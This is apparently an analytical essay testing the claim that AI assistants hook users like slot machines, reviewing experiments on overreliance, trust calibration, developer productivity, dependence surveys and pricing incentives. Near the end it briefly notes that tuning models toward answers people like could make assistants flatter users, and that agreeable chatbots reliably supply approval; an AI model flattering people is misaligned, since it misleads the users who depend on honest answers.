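In the first study, people who reported more trust in AI followed more wrong answers. Each one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This fits the third link, but Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles and did not vary it. Someone who had just taken the assistant's advice seven times might report more trust because they had done so.

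*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with an AI assistant that was nearly always wrong. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without the assistant and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

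In the next experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With this incentive, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their rate of correct answers with AI rose to 17%, but their confidence barely changed, at 74.

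Marcoccia and colleagues then reminded people of the payments before every question. Participants with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without payments, while those without AI declined 41% of the time. Shaw argues in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that showing people an AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. That is a fair warning, since only the second method shows who chooses to ask, but participants declined to answer at almost the same rate when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

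These participants accepted errors from an assistant they had barely used, and in the film experiments it had almost no successes to reward them with. People can therefore rely on an assistant's wrong answers without first getting hooked on its unpredictability. The participants may have trusted it because other assistants had served them well, in which case the second link could still play some part. Experiments lasting a few minutes cannot show where that initial trust came from.

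### What people will pay for an unreliable tool

In the experiments so far, advice was free and people relied on it too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) charged for AI help and found something closer to underuse. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, and participants saw a summary of the results. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

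After each bid, the software drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and the others did not. The bid determines whether someone buys but not how much they pay, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance of winning is worth to them. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, would bid $0.45 for a 90% chance of winning $0.50.

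| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Risk-neutral bid at that failure rate | Average bid as a share of risk-neutral bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

If the tool's success rate carried over to the new diagrams, people bid too little for it and adjusted too little to its failures. Average bids were only 6 cents lower for the worst tool than for the best, while risk-neutral bids would have been 20 cents lower. The small sample does not explain this, because someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should have bid $0.42, $0.33 and $0.25 after seeing ten attempts, a difference of 17 cents between the best and worst tools.

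Participants had sensible reasons to bid low. They had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves, which took effort and added another way to fail, and some people dislike even small gambles. But these reasons explain the low bids better than they explain why bids barely changed with the failure rate participants had seen. The same averages would result if 30% of participants bid according to that rate and the other 70% bid 19 cents regardless. The real mixture is probably messier, but many people seem to have given the tool's record little weight.

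Participants bid least for the tool that failed half the time, which was the least predictable of the three. Unpredictability therefore did not make the tool more attractive here, although participants were watching someone else's results, which is less absorbing than waiting for one's own. They undervalued the most reliable tool the most. Gans's model of jagged intelligence also predicts underuse, but because users cannot see where the tool fails.

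People can rely too much on free advice and still bid low for a paid tool. Jones and colleagues' participants heard a persuasive argument for a particular answer, while those in the diagram experiment had to bid before they saw any output, with the failure rate fresh in their minds. Automation researchers have similarly found that people can be complacent about a system that is already running but averse to one they have watched fail.

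Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. It failed on the simplest ones for half of the participants and on the most complex ones for the rest. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to do more damage, as earlier research had suggested. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, which is not a significant difference. Easy failures did lower ratings of how useful AI is slightly more than hard ones. Failures on easy tasks may therefore hurt a tool's reputation without much changing how people use it.

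### When people fail to learn

Feedback was essential in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but people often do not react to it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was correct, and then rated how likely the AI was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

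The original analysis found that people adjusted their ratings in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. The reanalysis shows that this average combines many ratings that did not change with some that did. The ratings that changed did so by about 95% of what Bayes' rule implies. That figure somewhat overstates how well people adjusted because it excludes every time they ignored the evidence.

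Someone may learn from a result without changing their rating. Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier results. One more success should raise the estimate to about 73%, and one failure should lower it to about 64%. A user who moves the slider only in steps of five might reasonably leave it alone after a success but should move it after a failure. People were more likely to change their rating when the outcome differed more from what they had expected.

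However, rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants who never changed a rating in 30 trials started about as well calibrated as everyone else, with an average error of about 30 percentage points. By the end of a task, their error was still 30 points, while the others had reduced theirs to 21. The results they saw were no less surprising, and neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation clearly predicted who would never change a rating. Feedback that improves calibration on average may therefore not improve it for many users.

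People learn much faster when a visible signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score was a useful clue. The AI was right half the time for everyone.

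| How the AI reported confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50%, higher when right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high overall | 55% | 87% |
| Too low overall | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, most people learned to discount an overconfident AI and to trust an underconfident one more. But 44% of people given a reversed confidence signal failed to learn it, compared with less than 15% in each of the other three groups, even though a perfect learner could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time in all four. By the end, those who failed were mostly ignoring the AI's confidence, having learned that their first assumption was wrong but not that the signal was reversed.

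Real assistants rarely give a clear signal of whether an answer is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reported similar confidence in its right and wrong answers. When the model's confidence and people's own were used to decide whose answer to accept, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

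Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the model was least sure about by showing them its two most likely answers and an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They became better at adopting good answers, gaining 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not clearly improve at rejecting bad ones, since the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

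Practice without feedback seems to help little, even when a system displays a lot of information about itself. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people judged 15 predictions by a skin-cancer classifier, which is not a language model. They saw a reliability score and a map of the image areas that had influenced each prediction, but were not told the correct diagnoses. Their calibration did not improve from the first case to the last. However, people judged individual cases better when they were told beforehand that small distortions of an image could change the prediction. A specific warning about how a tool fails may therefore help more than practice without feedback.

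### Generalising from one answer

Even a user who learns perfectly from feedback has to decide which other requests a result applies to. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people making this judgement. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, a computer model could partly predict the revisions from the text of the questions.

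Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can serve people worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its users soon learn to ask it about nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its users may see it handle hard calculus and assume that it can do all of mathematics. If they ask about the three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. They still get twice as many right answers as users of the first model, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

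The data for the models of the time showed the same pattern. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have given them, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. Those rankings are out of date because current models fail at different things, but users still have to infer from limited experience where a model will succeed.

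Later experiments suggest that users do not always jump to conclusions. Most of the ratings that Biswas and colleagues analysed did not change even when the next request was of the same kind, and bids for the diagram tool hardly depended on which diagrams it had failed to draw. People seem to draw strong conclusions from some results and none from many others. A user's beliefs about what an assistant can do may therefore depend heavily on which few answers happened to impress or annoy them.

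### Predictability at equal accuracy

None of these experiments holds an assistant's accuracy constant while varying how predictable its failures are, and measures whether people return to it, trust it and accept its errors. The experiments also fix the number of questions or trials, so they cannot show how long people would have kept using the assistant if they had been free to stop.

The diagram experiment comes close, because the tool failed equally often whether its failures fell on easy or hard tasks. But in both cases the failures fell at one end of the range of difficulty, so they were probably about equally easy to spot. The two cases differed in whether the failures matched people's expectations. Anthis and colleagues recommend that the next experiments vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors.

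Earlier studies used simpler systems. According to *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied how different kinds of AI errors affect people's understanding of a system, which they measured by how well people performed with it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers gave AI players in a battle game deliberate flaws. One stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a flaw could lure the enemy elsewhere. The paper suggests that people may do better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one they cannot predict.

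However, a pattern in an assistant's errors helps only the users who notice it. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants looked for stalled blood vessels in videos with help from assistants that the researchers had tuned to make different kinds of errors. Most participants thought their assistant erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels, whichever assistant they had used. Users can therefore find an assistant's failures unpredictable even when the failures are regular enough for an engineer to describe.

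The experiment by Li and Steyvers gives the best evidence of how much predictability helps users. Participants whose AI reported confidence in the ordinary way judged 48% of its wrong answers to be right in the first ten trials but only 18% in the last ten, although the AI had not become more accurate. If the researchers had shuffled the confidence scores to remove any information, participants could not have expected to judge more than half of the AI's answers correctly, however much they practised. This supports the simpler explanation of why intermittent success does harm, which is that users accept errors because they cannot tell which answers to doubt. Shuffling the scores for one group and letting all participants decide when to stop using the AI would also show whether unpredictability keeps people coming back.

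## What people do with assistants in daily use

Any compulsion to keep prompting ought to be visible in daily use, where people decide for themselves when to stop, unlike in the experiments with language models, where the researchers decided. The causes of such a compulsion are harder to separate in daily use, though, because people choose their own tools and often have an employer who wants them to use AI more.

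### Accounts of compulsive prompting

The post that Thomas relies on, Armin Ronacher's *Agent Psychosis*, describes lost sleep and a "dopamine hit" from working with agents. It suggests two reasons for the excessive prompting. Building had become so easy that Ronacher made things without asking whether they were worth having, and enthusiasts who mix only with other enthusiasts can go a long time before anyone questions their work.

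This account includes little failure. The agent kept producing tools, and the disappointment came later, when they went unused. That fits Thomas's idea of output that feels like a win much better than the idea that people come back because they can't tell whether the next attempt will work.

*Just one more prompt* attributes programmers' late-night prompting to unpredictable rewards and also to the loss of pauses in their work. Programmers used to wait for code to compile, for slow tests and for colleagues' reviews, which gave them a chance to notice how late it was. An agent that is always ready removes those pauses, and would do so even if it succeeded every time. The post also mentions someone who drove 76 minutes at night to fetch a laptop because they couldn't stand being away from their credits. They may have craved another prompt or simply not wanted to waste the credits.

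Novelty may also have played a part, since Ronacher's two sleepless months came right after discovering Claude. Five months after that post, Ronacher is much warier in *The Coming Loop* (2026), which discusses programs that send an agent back to work, or pass its task to another agent, until some check is satisfied. Ronacher has had little success with these loops for code that matters, and wants to be able to explain such code without asking a machine. But Ronacher expects to need the loops because attackers and competitors will use them. Someone can therefore plan to use a tool more without trusting or enjoying it.

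Loops also make users' persistence harder to measure. If a program retries nine times overnight while the user sleeps, the number of retries can't be used to infer the user's state of mind. Agents have also slowed down. Ronacher describes one working for 30 minutes or more without interruption, compared with the thirty-second cycle in *Just one more prompt*.

In *Building Blocks and Patterns for the Agentic Age*, a programmer recalls feeling less compulsion to use the "slop machine", partly because of better habits and partly from learning to trust the tool more. This differs from the slot-machine claim, in which compulsion and trust rise together.

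These accounts show that some skilled people have found it hard to stop prompting, and the accounts are a good source of ideas about why. We can't tell from them how common the experience is, because people who find an assistant mildly useful seldom write about it. The writers also can't know how much they would have prompted an equally good agent whose failures they could predict.

### Developers who misjudged their speed

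Thomas also relies on METR's trial from the first half of 2025. According to the blogger Dubach, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in the trial. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) restates the result. The tools are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still interesting.

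Developers can easily misjudge how AI affects their speed because they see how long a task takes with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. By METR's figures, a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have to think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand.

METR varied whether developers could use AI, not how predictable it was, so the result is not yet evidence that a reward schedule had an effect. A tool that slowed people down in the same way every time might have produced the same illusion of speed, especially if waiting for an agent feels easier than typing. Although the developers misjudged the AI's speed, they may have known exactly how often its code was wrong.

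Even people who don't find uncertainty attractive could persist too long if they overestimate how much time an assistant saves. In the earlier calculation, a user of the 30% assistant who stood to save 30 minutes should stop retrying after 6 failures. If that user overestimated the saving by half, they would stop after 8.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but more developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, which is roughly what random assignment required. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

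METR collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers in its second study of whether AI saves developers time. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the recruitment problem when it reports that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks tended to be the ones where people expected AI to help most.

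These refusals seem better explained by a wish to save time than by the craving that the slot-machine account might suggest. The developers held back particular tasks, such as those that one of them expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Someone hooked on uncertainty would have no special reason to hold back those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept 18 avoidable hours of work.

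The expected savings may still be exaggerated. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident both were overstating their gains.

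METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 result, so learning about a common mistake may help people avoid it, but they may also have overcorrected or had different work. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. But nobody had to pay, and enthusiasts may well have been overrepresented because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

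METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's staff did tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, a coding agent. The estimate relies on a language model's guesses of how long each task would have taken by hand, which are uncertain, as people's own guesses would be. The staff had also chosen which tasks to give the agent.

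### More code and less review

If assistants mainly gave people a feeling of progress, activity would rise much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found such a gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared what the two groups did next. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

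| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so each release contained about twice as many commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing changes. They also examined four app marketplaces, where new apps had generally become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown. More of the new apps also failed to find even a modest audience.

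Ronacher's unused tools now seem less unusual, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people just need time to find them. A 30% rise in releases also suggests that at least some of the progress is real. Self-selection could account for part of the rise, because people may take up an AI tool just as they start an ambitious project, and matching them on past activity would not reveal that.

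In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share of changes that were later undone did not rise. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output by a factor of about 1.5. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused, because it reached everyone at once.

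The company's records allow a rough check on stories of people prompting through the night. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers were active on about one more day a month. These changes are small, although averages could hide a few people who worked through the night. Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer in nine months, while pull requests rose only 1.7-fold. Developers may have been retrying more often, but agents that worked longer on each task would also have increased spending. The company set no limit on spending, so developers had little reason to economise.

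Three months after starting with AI, developers produced about 1.3 times as much as colleagues whose AI use had not changed. After nine months they produced about 1.4 times as much, so novelty does not explain the extra output very well.

Workplace pressure is harder to dismiss as a reason for heavy use. He and colleagues note that Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt AI tools, and Thomas describes managers who set quotas for AI-written code. The Next Web reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of token use. In the logs, someone who keeps prompting because a manager counts tokens looks the same as a compulsive user. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when the company announced its target and rose mainly as individual developers took up the tools.

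The company's reviewers could not keep up as the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. On those figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The falling shares may therefore reflect the higher volume rather than growing trust in AI.

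There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers to do this work. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. The reviewers seem to have run short of time. Participants in the flight-simulator experiments likewise became complacent only when other tasks competed for their attention.

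*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a larger difference across 224 organisations, where AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. But reviewers also commented less on other code. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code written with AI and to 46% for other code. Trust in AI can't easily explain the decline for other code, unless much of it was also AI-written and the researchers' methods missed it.

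The steady share of reverted changes is only limited evidence that the company was right to review less. Developers revert a change after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, so the company may have been accumulating errors that nobody had found yet.

### Looking for signs of addiction

Unlike these productivity studies, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) asked 119 software practitioners whether they felt able to stop using assistants. The survey found mostly functional dependence, meaning that people had made assistants part of their routine because the tools were useful. When they imagined a day without them, 45 people expected to be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. Most were not comfortable putting AI-written code into use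 without human review. The researchers concluded that addiction-related behaviour was marginal.

The answers to the researchers' direct questions were less reassuring. On most of the ten items about addiction, more than half of participants chose "often" or "very often". Many said they spent longer with the tools than they had intended, or had planned to rely on them less and failed. The researchers' conclusion depends on giving more weight to participants' written answers than to these ratings. But the written answers were about how a day without AI would affect people's work, a question unlikely to prompt anyone to describe a loss of control.

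The answers to the direct questions are also hard to interpret. A clear majority of participants said that they often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to complete their work. It seems unlikely that most software teams operate this way, so some participants probably read the questions loosely or gave high answers throughout. Those who reported spending longer than intended may also have just been dealing with a stubborn bug. The survey therefore leaves the amount of compulsive use quite uncertain, and it had no question about whether unpredictable results contributed to such use.

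Testimony is stronger about chatbots that people use for company. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study by Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared that they were. Some were absorbed in role play, some were emotionally attached to the chatbot, and others could not stop asking questions. People described anxiety when they tried to quit and harm to their work or relationships.

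The researchers chose posts about chatbot addiction, so the sample can't show how common it is. The posts do suggest causes, including loneliness, instant feedback and the chatbots' agreeableness. People can count on approval from an agreeable chatbot, whereas a slot machine's rewards are unpredictable. The endless questioning fits the slot-machine claim most closely, but it could also come from answers that are reliably quick and interesting.

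In a four-week experiment in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that heavier use caused them, because lonely people may chat more. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it, and either could have led to the other.

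### Rising use and falling trust

Surveys that ask about both use and trust are the most direct evidence on the second link of the slot-machine claim, that returning to an assistant raises trust in it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use rose while trust fell among the more than 49,000 developers surveyed. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the share of developers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. Another breakdown of the same survey puts trust at 33%, below the 46% who distrusted the tools.

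New users can't explain the whole fall in trust, though they might have lowered the average if the last people to adopt AI were the most sceptical. Suppose the 40% and 29% describe only people who used AI or planned to, and none of the newcomers trusted it. Out of every 100 developers, about 30 would have trusted it in the first year and 24 in the second. All 24 would be among the 76 who already used AI or planned to in the first year, so trust within that group would still have fallen from 40% to 32%.

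This assumes that similar people answered each year, which is uncertain because they choose whether to take part. Comparisons with 2026 are even harder because, as Our World in Data notes, Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use after the 2025 survey. He and colleagues cite the 2026 survey for a daily-use figure of over 70%, compared with 47.1% in 2025, but the real increase may be smaller.

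Use has grown among the general public too. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows adoption generally rising, although some recent workplace data suggest a decline. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, according to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

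Low trust is not necessarily a mistake. AI Directory (2026) reports that 49% of people in the Quinnipiac poll trusted AI-generated information "only some of the time". For a tool that succeeds intermittently, this answer may be the best calibrated one available. Similarly, developers' trust could have fallen because they now give assistants harder work, on which the tools fail more often.

If using assistants reliably made people trust them more, trust should have grown as use spread. The surveys don't show that growth, which makes a strong effect of use on trust hard to believe. A weaker effect is still possible, because bad publicity might have lowered trust even further if people had not been using the tools. Trust may also rise among users who miss an assistant's errors, as the formal models predict, and fall among those who notice them. Researchers would have to follow the same people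 over time to separate these possibilities.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21, 36 and 23 people at a German university in three waves over six months, though some people left and others joined between waves. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, while people's confidence that they could prove their answers correct declined on harder problems. On the hardest problem, belief that the answer was correct exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

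That gap suggests overreliance, but it comes from very few people, since 47.8% accuracy means 11 of 23 were right. The researchers asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they thought their solution was correct, but seem to have measured accuracy across everyone, so the two figures may describe partly different people. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI or the difficulty of the problems caused the overconfidence.

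Low trust has not stopped people from using what assistants produce. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. Comparing the 66% with the 21% in the Quinnipiac poll doesn't establish that people accept work they don't trust, because that poll included people who never use AI, and workers can choose to give assistants the jobs that assistants do well. Epoch AI also asked about editing, not checking, and a careful worker may verify every figure in a draft and find nothing to change.

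Workers surveyed by Epoch AI also said that roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks now took longer than before. This is perhaps the closest any of these surveys comes to showing people persisting with a tool that isn't helping them. But some may be doing the work more thoroughly, following instructions, or practising with a tool they expect to be useful later. Asking the same workers why they still use AI for those tasks, and whether they would continue if nobody required it, would help distinguish these reasons.

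## Whether business incentives reward variability

When a user retries a failed request, either the user or the company pays for the extra computing, depending on the company's pricing. Thomas writes that slot machines and language models are both "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction", and points out that developers tune models to give answers people like. This tuning could explain why an assistant flatters its users, but not why it would succeed unpredictably.

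### Design, tolerance and accident

Companies might design unpredictability into their assistants, tolerate it because it pays, or produce it by accident while trying to get rid of it.

To prove that a company deliberately made its assistant erratic to bring users back, critics would need something like an internal experiment in which the company compared two equally accurate versions and chose the more erratic one because users returned more often. Showing that a company knowingly added variation is not enough, because it may have had another reason. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of them, describes two versions of the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable 5. On a test of command-line work, those safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and handed the rest of the job to a less capable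 model. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. A user who doesn't know what triggers the safeguards may find the results erratic, but Anthropic added the safeguards to prevent misuse.

To prove that a company tolerates intermittent failures, critics would have to show that it knew of an affordable fix and held it back because the failures brought in money. Slow progress on reliability could also mean that the problem is hard.

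If unpredictability is an accident, it should persist even where it costs the company money, and the company should be spending money to reduce it. Some of it looks accidental. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allowed it, and results still varied. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on how many other requests the server is handling, which seem unlikely to have been designed as a reward schedule.

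### Who profits from a retry

Suppose each attempt at a task costs an AI company 3 cents, and users recognise a good answer at once and retry until they get one. One company charges 5 cents per attempt. Another charges $20 a month to a user who brings it 300 tasks.

| | 50% success | 25% success |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 2 | 4 |
| Profit per task at 5 cents an attempt | 4 cents | 8 cents |
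| Monthly profit on the $20 fee | $2 | −$16 |

With the worse assistant, the company that charges per attempt earns twice as much, while the company that charges a flat fee goes from a small profit to a large loss.

These figures assume that users never give up. If they stop after two attempts, the company charging per attempt makes 3 cents a task from the better assistant and 3.5 cents from the worse one, so most of the advantage disappears.

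Users may also leave. With 300 tasks a month and unlimited retries, the company charging per attempt makes $12 a month from a user of the better assistant and $24 from a user of the worse one. If 5% of the better assistant's users leave each month, they stay for 20 months on average, and the company makes $240 from each. It makes more from the worse assistant only if fewer than 10% of that assistant's users leave each month. Those users have good reason to leave, since they pay 20 cents for each finished task and could pay 10 elsewhere. But people often misjudge how much time AI saves them, so some may not notice the bad deal.

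A company that charges a flat fee earns the most from customers who keep paying but make few requests, and it would be better off losing a user who costs it $16 a month. It therefore wants people to stay subscribed but gains nothing when they retry.

The patterned and erratic assistants from the formal models both succeed half the time and differ only in whether users can foresee the failures. Of the example's 300 tasks, users of the patterned assistant request only the 150 it can do, while users of the erratic one request all 300 and need 600 attempts.

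| | Patterned failures | Erratic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in a month | 150 | 300 |
| Monthly profit at 5 cents an attempt | $3 | $12 |
| Monthly profit on the $20 fee | $15.50 | $2 |

Charging per attempt rewards unpredictability in this example, which is the best theoretical reason to suspect that companies tolerate it. But users of the erratic assistant also get twice as much done, so part of the extra profit comes from a more useful product. With a flat fee, the company would much prefer failures that users can foresee.

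### How companies charge in 2026

Many assistants now combine a subscription with charges for extra use. On June 1, GitHub (2026) switched its programming assistant, Copilot, from counting requests to charging for the tokens each job uses. A $10 monthly plan now includes $10 of credits, and users can buy more when those run out. GitHub said that a quick question and an agent session lasting hours could previously cost the user the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the rising cost.

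While a Copilot user's included credits for the month last, a retry after a failure costs GitHub money and brings in no extra revenue. If the user then starts buying credits, each retry now adds revenue. GitHub says it made the change because long sessions are expensive, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it wanted more retries. Still, the change gives GitHub less financial reason to prevent them.

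The same change removed one source of uneven quality. Users who ran out of premium requests could previously continue with a cheaper model, so the quality of their results could drop partway through the month. Now they have to buy credits or stop.

Business customers can limit what they spend on retries. GitHub lets them share credits across the organisation, set budgets for individual users and block further spending once the credits run out. An employer can ask why one team uses far more credits than another, whereas a person working alone may never add up the cost of failed attempts.

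Retries can be very expensive with the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), developers pay $8 per million tokens read by the model and $40 per million written, less than for the previous version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that, at the highest effort setting, an average task in the firm's own tests costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes. If such a task succeeded half the time, a customer who retried until it worked would on average spend about $53 and wait nearly an hour and a half, which few customers would overlook.

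Charging by the token also rewards long answers. At that effort setting, Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Customers choose the setting, so the higher count isn't evidence of padding. But a company that wanted to sell more tokens could make its answers longer, which would probably annoy customers less than giving them wrong answers.

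Advertising gives companies a different reason to want heavy use. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan, but not on its more expensive plans. Advertisers can pay for each view or each valid click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If they pay by the view, a retry that displays another ad brings in more money.

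ChatGPT earns little ad revenue per user. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. At the higher rate, this comes to about $2.50 per user a year, or 5 cents a week. The figure must be higher for people who see ads, because the user count includes paying subscribers and people in countries without ads.

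A retry is profitable only if the extra ad brings in more than the extra answer costs. At the 3 cents per answer assumed above, an ad beside every answer would have to earn $30 per thousand views to cover the computing. A short chat answer may well cost much less than that, but OpenAI planned to show an ad only when a product was relevant to the conversation, so someone repeatedly asking why a spreadsheet formula fails is unlikely to see many ads.

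Usage limits also suggest that extra requests often lose AI companies money, which gives them a reason to ration use that casinos don't have. OpenAI presented ads as a way to give people "fewer usage limits", and GitHub expects its new billing to reduce the need to restrict heavy users.

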